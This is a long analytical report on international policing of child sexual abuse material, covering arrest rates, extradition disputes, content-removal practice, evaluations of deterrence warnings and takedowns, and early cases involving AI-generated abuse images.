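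Police in Colombia arrested a parent of a five-year-old abuse victim. INTERPOL's image database was crucial in that case because it linked several files, some of them years old, that showed the same child. An investigator with only one file would have had fewer clues and might not have realised that the abuse was continuing.

Authorities in Argentina, Costa Rica, Ecuador, Peru and Spain all found teenagers in groups where members requested and shared abuse material. Police have to decide whether to treat a 15-year-old in such a group as a suspect, a victim or both, and an arrest total doesn't show how they decided.

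### Arrests, suspects and accounts

The agencies publish different figures, so only some operations allow a comparison between arrests and users. A dash in the table means the announcements and news reports give no total.

| Operation | Users, accounts or customers | Suspects identified | Arrests | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playpen, by May 2017 | 150,000+ | – | 898 | 351 identified or rescued |
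| Kidflix, by April 2025 | 1.8 million | 1,393 | 79 | 39 protected |
| Operation Alice, March 2026 | About 10,000 | 440 | – | – |
| Norwegian-led, July 2026 | – | – | 28 | 3 safeguarded |
| Italian-led, September 2026 | 996 | – | 19, including Singapore | – |
| INTERPOL, October 2026 | – | – | 95 | 1 rescued |

Police had arrested 79 people in the Kidflix case, equal to 5.7% of the suspects they had identified and 0.004% of the site's 1.8 million users. The Playpen arrests equal about 0.6% of its users, based on the FBI's figure of more than 150,000, which appears in a news report reposted by the blog citiupdates (2017). The Italian-led operation had the highest share, at 1.9% of accounts.

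These percentages don't measure an offender's chance of being caught, because the totals count accounts rather than people. Someone who opens a new account whenever he loses a password or wants to cover his tracks may be counted ten times. Another person may register once and never return, and a few accounts may belong to undercover police. The agencies also describe the Kidflix total differently. Europol refers to users who logged on, while the Bavarian government refers to registered users.

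Only a very large correction would change the general picture. Even if every Kidflix user had ten accounts, the site would have had 180,000 users, and police would have identified 0.8% of them and arrested 0.04%.

The higher arrest rate in the Playpen case doesn't prove that its investigators did better. The FBI's count came more than two years after it took over the site, whereas Europol's came three weeks after the Kidflix server was seized, when police had barely started on the 3,000 devices. Countries also differ in how readily they arrest people. Of the two suspects identified in Norway, police had arrested one and were still investigating the other.

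Whether police identify a user probably depends largely on payment records. Many of the 1.8 million Kidflix users may never have paid, so payment records could not have led police to them. Operation Alice gives a better idea of a paying user's risk of being identified, because its total consists of customers. Police identified 4.4% of them.

The totals for children are even harder to compare. "Identified" can mean that police have learned the name of a child whose abuse ended years ago, while "safeguarded" may refer to a child who was in the house during a search. Both counts matter, but adding them together would be misleading.

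### What the successful operations had in common

In each operation, many offenders depended on something that police could seize, trace or enter. Playpen and Kidflix each ran on a server. The Norwegian suspects had all paid for access, and the members of the Italian-led network trusted the same few administrators. Once investigators controlled that shared point, they could find users in many countries without starting a new investigation for each one.

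The lead agency then had to pass its results to foreign police and depend on them to follow up the leads, because Bavarian police could not arrest a man in Tirana and the Italians could not arrest two men in Singapore. It helped that the leads were specific, such as an address or a payment linked to a person, and that the receiving country already treated the conduct as a crime. The operations also required long investigations, about three years for Kidflix and almost five for Operation Alice. Few police forces could spend that long on minor offences.

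The FBI found Playpen partly by luck, because Chase made a mistake and someone abroad noticed it. A more careful administrator might have kept the site hidden for years.

It is harder to say how often these conditions lead to success, because agencies publicize the server seizures that led to arrests and seldom announce the ones that identified nobody. They also choose when to count, and the early totals get the most publicity. Acquittals and abandoned cases come later, if the agencies publish them at all.

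The same methods should work against AI services that have customers. Offshore "nudification" sites and sellers of models tuned to produce abuse images both have servers and take payments. Police used a seller's customer records this way in Operation Cumberland, a 2025 case involving AI-generated CSAM. But someone who runs a free model at home and shares nothing uses no service that police could take over.

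Police can still catch an offender who uses AI privately if he also uses such a service. One of the 28 men in the Norwegian-led operation had been using AI extensively to generate illegal material. Police found him because he was suspected of paying for access to a forum, and his AI use alone might never have led them to him.

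## Case reports: suspects out of reach, wrong suspects and material left online

Most of what the public knows about failures in cross-border cases comes from judges, journalists and suspects' lawyers. Their accounts tend to be more detailed and more critical than police announcements. Some of the failures happened in operations that otherwise did well.

### Welcome to Video

Son Jong-woo, a South Korean in his early twenties, ran Welcome to Video, a dark-web site that sold abuse videos for Bitcoin. Police arrested him and seized the server in March 2018 (CNN, 2019). The site had 1.3 million accounts by then, according to Der Spiegel (2021). American prosecutors unsealed their charges in 2019 (CNN, 2019).

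As with Playpen and Kidflix, the server led police to users in many countries. By October 2019 they had arrested 337 people, equal to about 0.03% of the accounts. CNN lists 12 countries where police charged users. Investigators sent leads to 38 countries, though Security Affairs gives that figure as the number of countries where the suspects were.

A Korean court sentenced Son to 18 months in prison, which he completed in April 2020. Courthouse News contrasts this with the 15-year terms several of his American customers received. An American grand jury had indicted him on nine counts in August 2018. The United States asked Korea to extradite him for money laundering and other charges, according to The New York Times' *South Korea Denies U.S. Request to Extradite Operator of Child Pornography Site* (2020). The money laundering mattered most because Korea had already punished him for the videos.

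The Seoul High Court refused to extradite Son to the United States on 6 July 2020, and he was released that afternoon. BBC's *South Korea rejects US extradition request over child abuse website* reports that the judges thought keeping him in Korea would help the fight against child exploitation. Korean police were still investigating the site, and the court considered their work more urgent than the American case, according to Asia Economy. Asia Economy's *Court Wrong from Start to Finish* reports that the judges also said the purpose of extradition is not to send people wherever the punishment is harsher, and that Korea, as a sovereign state, could punish Son itself. The article's title comes from a furious response by Seo Ji-hyun, a Korean prosecutor. The court denied that it was letting Son off, and Cho's *'Welcome to Video' Son Jung-woo Will Not Be Extradited to the US* reports its view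 that he must face punishment in Korea.

The argument about the investigation seems fairly weak. Police had held the server for more than two years, and Korean officers could have asked to question Son in an American prison. The argument about sovereignty is harder to answer, since Korea was able to try him and did so again. In 2022 a Seoul court gave him two more years for concealing the site's proceeds and for illegal gambling, which brought his total to three and a half years. Steven Chase received 30 years for running Playpen, which had about a ninth as many accounts as Son's site.

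Michael Sherwin, then the acting US attorney in Washington, said he was disappointed but thanked South Korea's justice ministry for its efforts, according to The Korea Times (2020). The two governments had worked well together and their police had shared the server's data, but this did not bind the Korean judges, who had the final say.

### Eric Marques and Freedom Hosting

Irish police arrested Eric Marques in 2013 at the United States' request. He ran Freedom Hosting, a company that hosted anonymous websites, and the charges concerned abuse images on more than 100 of them, according to Peters & Peters' *Irish Supreme Court rejects Eric Marques’ extradition appeal* (2019). He was an Irish citizen and had lived in Ireland throughout the alleged offences. Irish authorities did not hand him to FBI agents at Dublin Airport until 23 March 2019, according to Peters & Peters' *Eric Marques extradited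 to the US*.

Two rounds of litigation, mostly about why he could not stand trial in Ireland, delayed his extradition, though Ireland never refused it. The High Court approved the extradition in December 2015, and he lost an appeal a year later. In the second round, he challenged the Irish prosecutor's decision not to charge him in Ireland and the justice minister's decision to surrender him.

Marques lost that second round in three courts in under two years. The High Court ruled against him in 2017, the Court of Appeal in June 2018 and the Supreme Court on 20 March 2019, according to the Supreme Court of Ireland's *Marques v Minister for Justice and Equality* (2019). Irish law lets the minister refuse some extraditions, and Marques argued that she should have used this power for him. The Court of Appeal held that the power gave him no personal right to stay, according to Irish Legal News'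 *Man sought by the USA on child pornography charges*. O'Loughlin (2018), in *Appeal against extradition to US of alleged child porn distribution king pin*, notes that he had brought several separate but related actions.

The FBI had gathered almost all the evidence against the Irish suspect, according to The Irish Times' *Why Irishman is to be extradited to US on child pornography charges*. For an Irish trial, the United States would have had to send that evidence to Dublin in a form an Irish court would accept, so extradition was probably simpler, even with the appeals.

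The delay did less damage than it might have because Freedom Hosting went offline within days of the arrest and Marques, who was in prison throughout, could not rebuild it. He pleaded guilty in the United States and was sentenced to 27 years in 2021. But his victims waited eight years for that sentence, and witnesses' memories could have faded if he had contested the charges.

Ireland could shorten such cases by making a suspect raise all his objections in one set of proceedings. According to the Irish Examiner's *Man with socialisation difficulties or a cold-blooded criminal?*, this case tested many little-used parts of Irish extradition law, so the next one may be quicker anyway. Ireland should still allow appeals, because a person facing up to 30 years on each of four charges in a foreign country should be able to ask a court whether the request is lawful.

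### Operation Ore

In 2002 American investigators gave British police a list of people whose credit cards had been used to pay for CSAM through Landslide, a company in Texas. British police launched Operation Ore that May. The totals usually cited are about 7,250 names, 4,283 homes searched, 3,744 arrests and 1,451 convictions. Another 493 people accepted a formal caution.

No British police force had prepared for a list that long. Eight months into the operation, police had arrested about 1,300 people. They started with suspects who worked or lived with children and left the rest until later. Newspapers were already reporting on the operation, so any guilty suspects among the rest had warning and time to destroy their hard disks. About 3,000 of the names never led to a search.

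The dispute is about what the list proved. A payment record identifies the card but not the person who used it. Landslide collected subscriptions for many websites and shared the income with their owners, so a dishonest owner could make money by charging subscriptions to stolen cards. It also sold access to lawful adult pornography. Police Professional's *Operation Ore defended* reports that Ross Anderson, a professor of security engineering at Cambridge, told the BBC that police had neither looked for nor understood the signs of large-scale card fraud.

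Jim Gamble, then head of CEOP, the British police agency for child exploitation, defended the operation. His agency accepted that a few people might have been victims of card fraud, but said none of them had been prosecuted. Police Professional reports that officers found "pornographic images", presumably illegal ones, on 2,300 of the 2,400 computers they investigated.

That is about 96%, which makes it very unlikely that most of the suspects were fraud victims. But officers had reason to begin with the strongest cases, so the rate for the whole list may have been lower. Even at 96%, very roughly 180 of the 4,283 searches would have found nothing. Some of those people may have been guilty but careful, while others were probably innocent.

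CEOP's assurance about prosecutions is also less reassuring than it sounds, because police were unlikely to prosecute someone they had accepted as a fraud victim, and the disputed cases involved people they did not believe. When officers found no images, prosecutors sometimes charged the suspect with inciting the site to distribute them, using the payment record as the main evidence. In *R v O'Shea* (2010), the Court of Appeal upheld a conviction for incitement and rejected the argument that a fraudster had used the man's card. A year later, in *Clifford v Chief Constable of Hertfordshire*, the High Court awarded a man £20,000 after finding that police had prosecuted him maliciously.

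An arrest could do most of its harm to an innocent person long before a trial. Employers suspended suspects, and social workers sometimes barred them from living with their own children while examiners worked through the backlog of computers. More than 30 people under investigation killed themselves, and nobody has established how many of them were innocent.

Police could have prevented some of this by checking whether the cardholder had reported fraud and whether the internet address recorded with the payment was near his home. More computer examiners would have cleared people sooner. These steps would have taken time and money, but none required a foreign government's permission.

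### What remained online after Boystown

German police closed Boystown, a dark-web forum with about 400,000 accounts, in April 2021. They arrested four alleged operators, one of them a German living in Paraguay. Der Spiegel reported that the pictures were available again five days later because an anonymous user had posted a partial copy of the forum on another one, which had 3.7 million accounts.

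It was easy to restore because police had seized the forum but not the files. Users of such forums usually store videos as password-protected files with ordinary file-hosting companies, rather than on the dark web, and share the links and passwords on the forum. The companies cannot see what the files contain, so they usually find out only if somebody tells them.

In *The internet forgets nothing, as long as it’s not supposed to forget*, Bongen and Moßbrucker describe how reporters from Der Spiegel and the broadcaster NDR spent about six hours collecting some 80,000 working links from the larger forum. They sent the links to the hosting services, which removed everything within 48 hours. One service finished in 42 minutes. The material came to 13.55 terabytes, about as much as a year of continuous high-definition video, and had been online for a year and a half on average. The owner of a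 small French service told Der Spiegel that no authority had ever contacted him about abuse material.

The Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) told Der Spiegel that its priority was to identify offenders and close forums, and that officers had to assess material carefully before asking anyone to delete it. Other authorities have added further reasons:

- The BKA has no legal power to delete files and can only ask a host to do so. It contacts hosts abroad through INTERPOL to avoid disrupting a foreign investigation, according to the Petitionsausschuss des Deutschen Bundestages (2023), the German parliament's petitions committee.
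- German police must investigate crimes they learn of, so they may not have a file deleted before assessing it and saving a copy. The state interior ministry that gives this reason, in Ministerium des Innern NRW's *Werden Missbrauchsdarstellungen im Darknet konsequent gelöscht?* (2025), also passes on a prosecutor's view that the main organisational obstacle is a shortage of staff.

The concern about evidence is reasonable for new pictures, which might show a child police could still rescue, but much weaker for files they have already saved. Bongen and Moßbrucker suggest that police download everything automatically, report the links at once, and examine the copies later. Staff shortages better explain why police leave material online, although the reporters' six hours make the job look easier than it would be for police, who would have to search 13 terabytes for unidentified victims and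 prepare evidence for trial.

INTERPOL's involvement may protect investigations abroad, but it is not always necessary. The reporters found no host in any country that ignored their messages. According to Bongen and Moßbrucker, the German parliament's research service concluded in 2009 that the BKA could write to foreign hosts directly.

Sceptics also say that offenders will upload the files again, and to a large extent they did. In the three months after the deletions, users uploaded more than 20 terabytes to the same services, more than the hosts had removed. The reporters answer that uploading takes far longer than copying a link, and that a host can block a file it has already deleted. The administrator of the larger forum told them that persistent deletion could "annoy users to death". One of the reporters later said that some forums had closed because deletion left them with nothing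 to offer.

### Germany's slow change of policy

After the reports, politicians promised to change the practice, and Bavaria's interior minister announced in 2022 that deletion would no longer depend on individual investigations. But in 2023 the federal and state interior ministers largely kept the old practice, and a draft for their June 2025 meeting still did not require police to search forums for links, as heise online's *Interior ministers propose monitoring abuse images online instead of deleting* reports.

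Police have changed their procedure more than one would expect from the ministers' decisions. By February 2026 an agreed rule required the unit running an investigation to ask hosts to delete the material once it had secured the evidence, according to the Bundesregierung's *Fragen zum systematischen Suchen und Löschen von bereits bekannten Darstellungen sexualisierter Gewalt* (2026). If officers had followed that rule in 2021, they would have reported Boystown's links. The government was still considering whether police should also search for known material outside their investigations, and had no timetable for deciding.

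The BKA was also building a system to send hosts large numbers of automated deletion requests, which the state interior ministry expected to be ready in summer 2025. The system could help a great deal with staffing, but automated requests can be wrong. Meister (2026) reports in *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist* that the BKA accused a hosting company of distributing CSAM over two lawful YouTube videos. Officers had evidently not checked the videos, and the BKA admitted the mistake only after a journalist asked. Bongen and Moßbrucker had argued that reporting links from abuse forums carried practically no risk to lawful content. That may be true of those forums, but someone needs to check links that come from elsewhere.

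German authorities received nearly 50,000 reports of abuse material in 2025, according to heise online's *BKA-Bericht* (2026), with particularly large growth in reports about foreign servers. Bongen and Moßbrucker cite an annual figure of about 6,800 from a few years earlier. These totals don't show how many reports came from dark-web forums, where Bongen and Moßbrucker collected 80,000 links in an afternoon.

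### Which failures a state can repair alone

| Case | Step that failed | Likeliest remedy | Does it need another state's consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welcome to Video | Action against the operator | Extradition, or a longer sentence in Korea | Yes |
| Marques | Action, delayed by more than five years | Faster appeals in Ireland | Yes, and Ireland gave it |
| Operation Ore | Identification of the offender | Better checks before searches, and more examiners | No |
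| Boystown | Action, in the form of removal | Deletion requests once police have the evidence | Seldom, if hosts cooperate |

Prosecutors in Operation Ore also struggled to produce usable evidence when they relied on a payment record alone. In the other three cases, police had identified their suspects and had evidence against them.

More money and better procedures could have prevented most of the harm in Operation Ore and after Boystown, and the governments involved could have provided both. The United States could not have changed the result in Seoul by spending more, nor could it have sped up the Irish courts, although Ireland could have.

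### An AI operator whose home state will not extradite

Suppose a man runs a subscription website that turns customers' photographs of children into AI-generated CSAM. He lives in one of the many countries that don't extradite their own citizens, and several of the children are in Portugal.

His own country may still try him. Under the Budapest Convention, a member that refuses to extradite someone because of his nationality must put the case to its own prosecutors if the other country asks. The treaty does not set a sentence, and he might receive 18 months, as Son did. He could then object to a second trial elsewhere for the same acts. The Portuguese should therefore send their evidence early, before a court in his country sentences him for a small part of what he did. If his country doesn't treat the images as a crime, or he has friends in its government, the Portuguese may have to wait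 until he travels somewhere that will arrest him.

His customers are easier to reach. If he rents a server in a country that cooperates, police there can seize it and send leads abroad, as they did with Welcome to Video. Operation Ore shows that a card payment to his site would not prove that the cardholder made anything. If the site also produces lawful pictures, most of its customers may be innocent. The server may hold the photographs each customer uploaded and the images the customer received, which would be much better evidence than a payment. Police should examine those files before they search anyone's home.

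Portugal can also act against the website without arresting its owner. He probably rents computing power and depends on a domain name and a payment company. The file hosts' response to the German reporters suggests that ordinary firms often act within days when they receive specific evidence. The owner can move to other suppliers, just as the forum users uploaded their files again, but he has to retain his paying customers during the move. If the authorities report the wrong site, they may shut down a lawful business, so an officer should check each request before sending it.

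Extradition is even less useful against a foreign company that breaks a rule for AI providers, because states extradite people for crimes and the company usually faces only a fine. A European regulator may have to rely on the firms that distribute the model in Europe, or on the company's wish to keep its customers there.

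## Measurement studies: whether enforcement reduces offending

Police arrested more than 1,200 people in the Playpen and Welcome to Video investigations, but arrest totals don't show whether anyone offended less afterwards. To find out, researchers have to estimate how much offending there would have been without the operation. They have done this fairly well for warning messages and for websites that sell cyberattacks. Such studies of abuse-forum closures are hard to find, so much of the evidence on closures comes from other crimes.

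### How researchers isolate an effect

Researchers can compare the number of offences counted before and after an intervention, but the result is misleading if anything else changed in between, including the method of counting. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) confirmed 13,182 reports of abuse imagery in 2013 and 68,092 in 2015, according to the online-safety charity Childnet. The IWF's *New tactics mean 137% increase in identified child sexual abuse imagery* explains that in 2014 its analysts had begun searching for material themselves instead of only waiting for reports, and that their number had grown from four to 12. Judged by these counts, any police operation in 2014 would have appeared to fail.

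A comparison group helps show how much of a fall in offending is due to a police operation. If offending falls by 10% where police acted and by 8% where they didn't, the operation probably accounts for only about two percentage points. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if the two places would have followed the same trend without the operation.

In an interrupted time series, researchers use many measurements, often weekly ones over several years, to estimate the trend and seasonal pattern and forecast what would have happened without the intervention. They then check whether the actual figures fall below the forecast, and for how long. Suppose a type of attack is growing by 100 a week and has reached 5,000 a week when police act. Ten weeks later the forecast is 6,000. If the actual figure is still 5,000, the operation may have prevented a sixth of that week's attacks,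 even though the number never fell. The method's weakness is that something else that happened in the same week as the operation may have caused the difference.

A randomised trial assigns the intervention by chance, so the groups should otherwise be alike. This is the strongest design, but police would be very unlikely to choose at random which abuse forums to leave open.

### Randomised trials of warnings

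Australian researchers led by Jeremy Prichard built a working fitness website for young men and put advertisements on it for pornography sites that did not exist. When a man clicked on one, software randomly sent him either straight to the fake site's entrance page or to a full-screen warning first. The researchers counted how many tried to enter. They could not lawfully or ethically offer anything resembling CSAM, so in two of the three trials the fake site claimed to show women barely over 18. In the other, it offered free access to anyone who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman.

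| Trial | Participants | Tried to enter, no warning | Tried to enter, warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–19, police or legal warning | 280 | 73% | About 50% |
| 2019–20, warning that sharing images of under-18s is a crime | 528 | 60% | 43% with text, 38% with animation |
| Published 2024, legal or therapeutic warning | 474 | About 75% | 35–47% |

*Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues, 2022) reports the first two trials. Based on those trials, CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's guide to crime-prevention programmes, rates the warnings "Effective". *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2024) found that messages encouraging men to seek help also worked, although the deterrent message had the largest estimated effect. Fear of the police therefore can't be the whole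 explanation. Some of the effect may come from the interruption itself, because the men in the control groups saw no extra page.

These effects are large, but they concern only one click. The researchers did not follow the men afterwards, so someone who turned back may have visited a different site soon after. Most participants were probably men under 33 who had come to read about fitness, and a committed offender might ignore the same warning.

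### Warnings on real searches

Since 2013, Google has shown a warning above the results of searches for abuse material. In February 2025 it replaced a message about reporting illegal content with one about the consequences for the searcher and where to get help. *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) compares about 697,000 search sessions in nine countries that received the new message with about 372,000 in five countries where Google showed no warning before or after the change. It measures how often someone who had made one such search made another in the same session.

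The new message reduced repeat searches by 3.8 percentage points, or roughly four fewer in every 100 sessions. The comparison is with the old warning, so it doesn't show how much better a warning is than none. The effect lasted until the data ended 14 weeks later. Because a session lasts a day at most, the study shows that the message kept working on the people who saw it, but not whether any individual stayed away for 14 weeks.

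News stories can also distort such data. In the fifth week after the change, the arrest of a former Danish politician led many people in Denmark to search on the subject just once. These one-time searches briefly made the comparison countries look better than they were.

Several of the researchers work for Google, which has an interest in the result, though outsiders could hardly have obtained these records.

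Pornhub tried a warning with a chatbot in the UK. According to IWF's *Pioneering chatbot reduces searches for illegal sexual images of children*, an independent review found that searches for this material fell while the chatbot was running, and that 82% of the people who triggered it did not appear to search again. Nobody knows how many of that 82% would have stopped anyway, so the figure is weaker evidence of deterrence than it seems.

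A much larger drop came after Google and Microsoft decided in 2013 to remove abuse material from their search results and show warnings. Steel (2015), in *Web-based child pornography*, tracked 72 search terms and found that searches for abuse material fell by 67% in a year, while searches for adult pornography held steady. Searches for abuse material neither fell nor rose on Yandex, a Russian search engine that had taken no such steps, so people apparently weren't switching to it.

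Steel could not rule out that people had moved to file-sharing networks or Tor. People who adopted code words missing from his list would also appear to have stopped. Publicity may have caused some of the fall, which began in July 2013, when the British prime minister publicly pressed the companies to act, about four months before they announced the changes.

### Abuse forums and the Tor network

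Research on Tor mostly describes offending during one period, and none of these studies measures what happens after police close a forum or arrest its users. *Investigating child sexual abuse material availability, searches, and users* (Nurmi, Paju and colleagues, 2024) analysed 110 million sessions on one Tor search engine and found that 11.1%, or about 12 million, sought CSAM. Of the people who answered its questionnaire for CSAM users, 48.1% said they wanted to stop, but the true share could be lower because people who want to stop may be more willing to respond. *Profiling Darkweb child sexual exploitation material forum members* (Van der Bruggen and Blokland, 2021) used more than 400,000 posts to study how members of one forum behaved while it was open.

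A researcher could use the 11.1% as a baseline by repeating the count before and after a major operation. The count would still miss the many users who reach forums through links from other members and never use a search engine.

### Websites that sell attacks

The best evidence on closures comes from a very different crime, the denial-of-service attack, which floods a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Sites called booters sell these attacks from a few dollars a month, often to teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of an online game. Researchers can count the attacks by running decoy computers that criminals unknowingly use to send them, but they have no equivalent way to count how often people view abuse images in private.

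*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used interrupted time series analysis on almost three years of weekly attack counts. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) used the same method to study two later waves of seizures by American, British and Dutch police.

| Intervention | Change in attacks worldwide | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking forum bans booter adverts, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
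| Sentencing of a man linked to a large booter, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Closure of Webstresser, a large booter, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing and other actions over the Mirai attack network, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 web addresses, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |
| Police seize 49 web addresses, December 2022 | −20% to −40% | 6 weeks at most |
| Police seize 13 web addresses, May 2023 | No clear effect | – |

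Collier and colleagues looked for dips in the data and then matched them to known events, which makes it easier to mistake a coincidence for an effect. But differences between countries make coincidence less likely. After Dutch police led the action against Webstresser, attacks fell in the United States and Germany but rose by 146% in the Netherlands for four weeks, probably in revenge.

The 2022 estimate may be too high, because attacks often fall around Christmas anyway. Two of the four datasets that Vu and colleagues used also showed a significant drop in December 2021, when there had been no seizures. Some of the researchers had helped police monitor and test the booters, so they had little reason to understate the results.

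Online adverts, one of the cheapest measures, seem to have worked at least as well as the seizures. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts telling people who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for about six months, while attacks on American targets kept rising. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds, according to Vu and colleagues, and its effect disappeared soon after the adverts stopped. Similar adverts elsewhere in Europe had mixed results.

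Dark-web drug markets are a second substitute. *The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions* used an interrupted time series to study 39 markets between 2013 and 2015. The number of sellers dropped by 627 after Operation Onymous, a large international police action, and by 910 after Evolution, then the largest market, closed for other reasons. The study counted sellers' aliases rather than sales or people, so a seller who reappeared under a new name would count as one departure and one arrival.

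Both substitutes differ from child exploitation in ways that could affect how offenders respond to enforcement. A bored teenager may stop using booters after one scare, but someone with a lasting sexual interest in children may look much harder for a replacement. But he also faces prison if police catch him, whereas police often let booter customers off with a warning. It isn't clear which difference matters more, so a figure like "six weeks" shouldn't be applied to abuse forums.

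### Displacement and what it costs offenders

Of the 48 booters that police seized in December 2022, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 that police seized in May 2023 came back. The operators also began to rely less on American companies to register their addresses, and those companies' share fell from 88% in the first wave to 69% in the second. If that continued, American police would find each wave harder to carry out.

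Of the 48 sites, 23 never returned, and those that moved and came back got 80–90% less traffic than before. Some operators wrote on their channels that the business had become too risky, and a few tried to sell their code.

Payment companies can cause similar disruption. *Stress Testing the Booters* (Karami, Park and McCoy, 2015) reports that seven of 23 booters closed after PayPal began acting against their accounts, and most of the others switched to payment methods such as Bitcoin. But only 11% of the PayPal customers at one large booter changed to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. Some of the other 89% may have bought attacks from a competitor rather than stopping.

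Enforcement can do serious damage to a particular site without reducing the crime much. In early 2023 the seized booters had lost most of their visitors, yet attacks were back to their old level within about six weeks. Customers had presumably found other sellers or methods. At least a quarter of the internet addresses that visited a seized booter also tried another seized one, so many customers already knew of other booters.

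*Like aspirin for arthritis* (Décary-Hétu, Faubert and colleagues, 2023) studied what drug buyers and sellers wrote on forums about police crackdowns and found a similar mixture. Some said they had quit, while others said they had moved to another site or changed their methods. These posts are weak evidence of deterrence, though, because people who quit completely may no longer post.

### Whether offenders seek ungoverned spaces

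Displacement would be a bigger problem for AI rules if it pushed offenders from hosted models to open-weight ones, where no company can see what they do. Lawless Space Theory, which Steel and others proposed in 2023, gives a reason to expect this. Under the theory, people are more likely to offend in online spaces where they believe that nobody is in charge, that they are anonymous and that police are unlikely to catch them. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, apply the theory to AI tools that people can download and use offline.

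The earlier search data only partly support the theory. Americans were 33 times more likely to use Yandex for abuse searches than their general use of the site would predict, which suggests that some offenders prefer a less supervised search engine. But when Google and Microsoft tightened their controls, searches on Yandex did not increase. The people who wanted an unsupervised search engine had apparently already found one, and most of the others didn't switch.

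Booter customers were even less careful. Only about 2% of visits to seized booters came through a public proxy or similar service that hides the user's IP address, and none came through Tor, although both are easy to use. The theory concerns what offenders believe, and many of these customers wrongly thought buying attacks was legal. Someone who thinks an offshore "nudification" site is safe has little reason to learn how to run a model at home.

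The theory therefore predicts that offenders will move to private models, but not how many will move or how quickly. Kale and colleagues' finding that most AI-generated abuse material already comes from open-weight models is consistent with this prediction. But offenders may have chosen those models because hosted ones refused their requests, regardless of any fear of the police. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to measure what users did after a hosted service that had tolerated abuse began reporting them. Nobody seems to have done this yet.

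### Evaluating an operation against AI misuse

Suppose police seize a "nudification" service that gets 100,000 visits a week, while its competitors get 300,000 between them. Eight weeks later the service is back under a new name with 10,000 weekly visits, and the competitors have 360,000. The police could truthfully announce a 90% fall in traffic to the service, but total visits to such services have fallen by 7.5%, from 400,000 to 370,000, because two-thirds of the visits the service lost went to competitors.

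Even the 7.5% figure is wrong if use was already growing. If visits had been rising by 10% every eight weeks, the forecast would have been 440,000, and the operation would have cut them by about 16%. Evaluators should therefore compare visits after the seizure with the forecast rather than with the week before it. To make that forecast, they would need weekly figures for at least a year beforehand, preferably two, since teenagers may use these services differently in school holidays. They should also record when new AI models come out, because a popular release could affect visits more than the operation did.

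Most of the effects on booters had disappeared within 13 weeks, so the evaluation should continue for at least six months. It should also use several measures, because each would miss something:

- Visits to the seized service, its successors and its competitors would show displacement between websites.
- Regular anonymous surveys of school pupils could ask whether anyone had made a sexual image of them. This comes closest to measuring the harm, and it includes images from private models.
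- Hosted providers could publish the number of abusive requests per million, using the same detection software throughout.
- A hotline could have analysts search the same places for the same number of hours each week, so that a change in the count would not simply reflect more searching.

Private use would remain the largest gap in the data. Downloads of models built for abuse give some indication of it, but one person can download a file once and use it for years. Police could record the share of seized computers that contain such a model, but that share would be informative only if they kept seizing computers from the same sorts of suspects.

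Police could also run a randomised trial with the service's customer records. If they had 5,000 low-risk customers to warn and could contact only 500 a month, they could choose the order at random. Comparing those already warned with those still waiting would show whether a warning reduced later use, at least on services whose records police could obtain. Police would have to exclude anyone who might be abusing a child from the trial and investigate them immediately.

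Researchers could start now by studying the EU's ban on AI systems that make such images, comparing visits to the same sites from inside and outside the EU before and after 2 December 2026. They don't need to collect the data in advance, because commercial web-traffic services keep past estimates. Vu and colleagues checked one such service against real visits to seized booters and found that its figures were too low but followed the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.81. Europeans who used a VPN to appear to be elsewhere would make the ban look more effective than it was, because their visits would shift from the EU's total to the comparison group's.

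## The first AI cases: police, regulators and civil courts

Police have used methods from child-exploitation investigations against a man who sold AI-generated CSAM. Regulators have pressed a large AI company to change its product, and city lawyers, victims and platforms have taken action against websites that "undress" people in photographs. These cases are few and recent, and they are public because somebody announced an arrest, filed a lawsuit or spoke to a reporter. An inquiry that ended without result, or a company that complied after one email, would probably not have become public.

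### Operation Cumberland

In autumn 2023, police abroad told Denmark's National Special Crime Unit (NSK) that someone using an anonymous account was making abuse images with AI and selling them to buyers in several parts of the world. NSK passed the tip to police in East Jutland, who arrested a man in Randers that November.

The defendant had made the pictures with programs on his own computer and distributed them through a website, a chat channel and a paid subscription, according to Retten i Randers' *AM2025.06.12V* (2025), which contains the judgments of the Randers district court and the high court that heard his appeal. He told the district court that he had set up the website because others had banned him over his pictures. The bans pushed him to a site where he took payments, which left a trail.

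Police found 36,209 images, 113 of them in the most serious of Denmark's three categories. None matched police records from earlier cases, so hash matching would not have found them. An examiner set aside pictures that were plainly fake, such as those showing people with three or four arms, but could not rule out that some of the rest were photographs of real people. Police also could not tell how many images the customers had obtained, because the man had given them access to a storage space.

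He had earned at least €3,329 in eight months. BBC's *Dozens arrested in global hit against AI-generated child abuse* reports that buyers made a "symbolic online payment" for a password. If all the money came from the 273 buyers police later identified, they paid about €12 each on average. These small payments gave police a way to find people in many countries.

NSK led the operation against the buyers, with Europol's support. By late February 2025, police in 19 countries had searched 33 homes, seized 173 devices and arrested 25 people, or about 9% of the identified buyers. Europol dated the arrests to 26 February, but Australian Federal Police's *Operation Cumberland* (2025) shows that one of two Australian suspects was charged the day before. New Zealand Police (2025) had arrested nobody at that point and were still making enquiries.

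Europol expected more arrests within weeks, but NSK still counted 25 in its report on the whole of 2025. Some of the other buyers may have been charged without an arrest. Police arrested the buyers 15 months after the seller, so anyone who noticed that the site had become inactive had plenty of time to wipe a hard disk.

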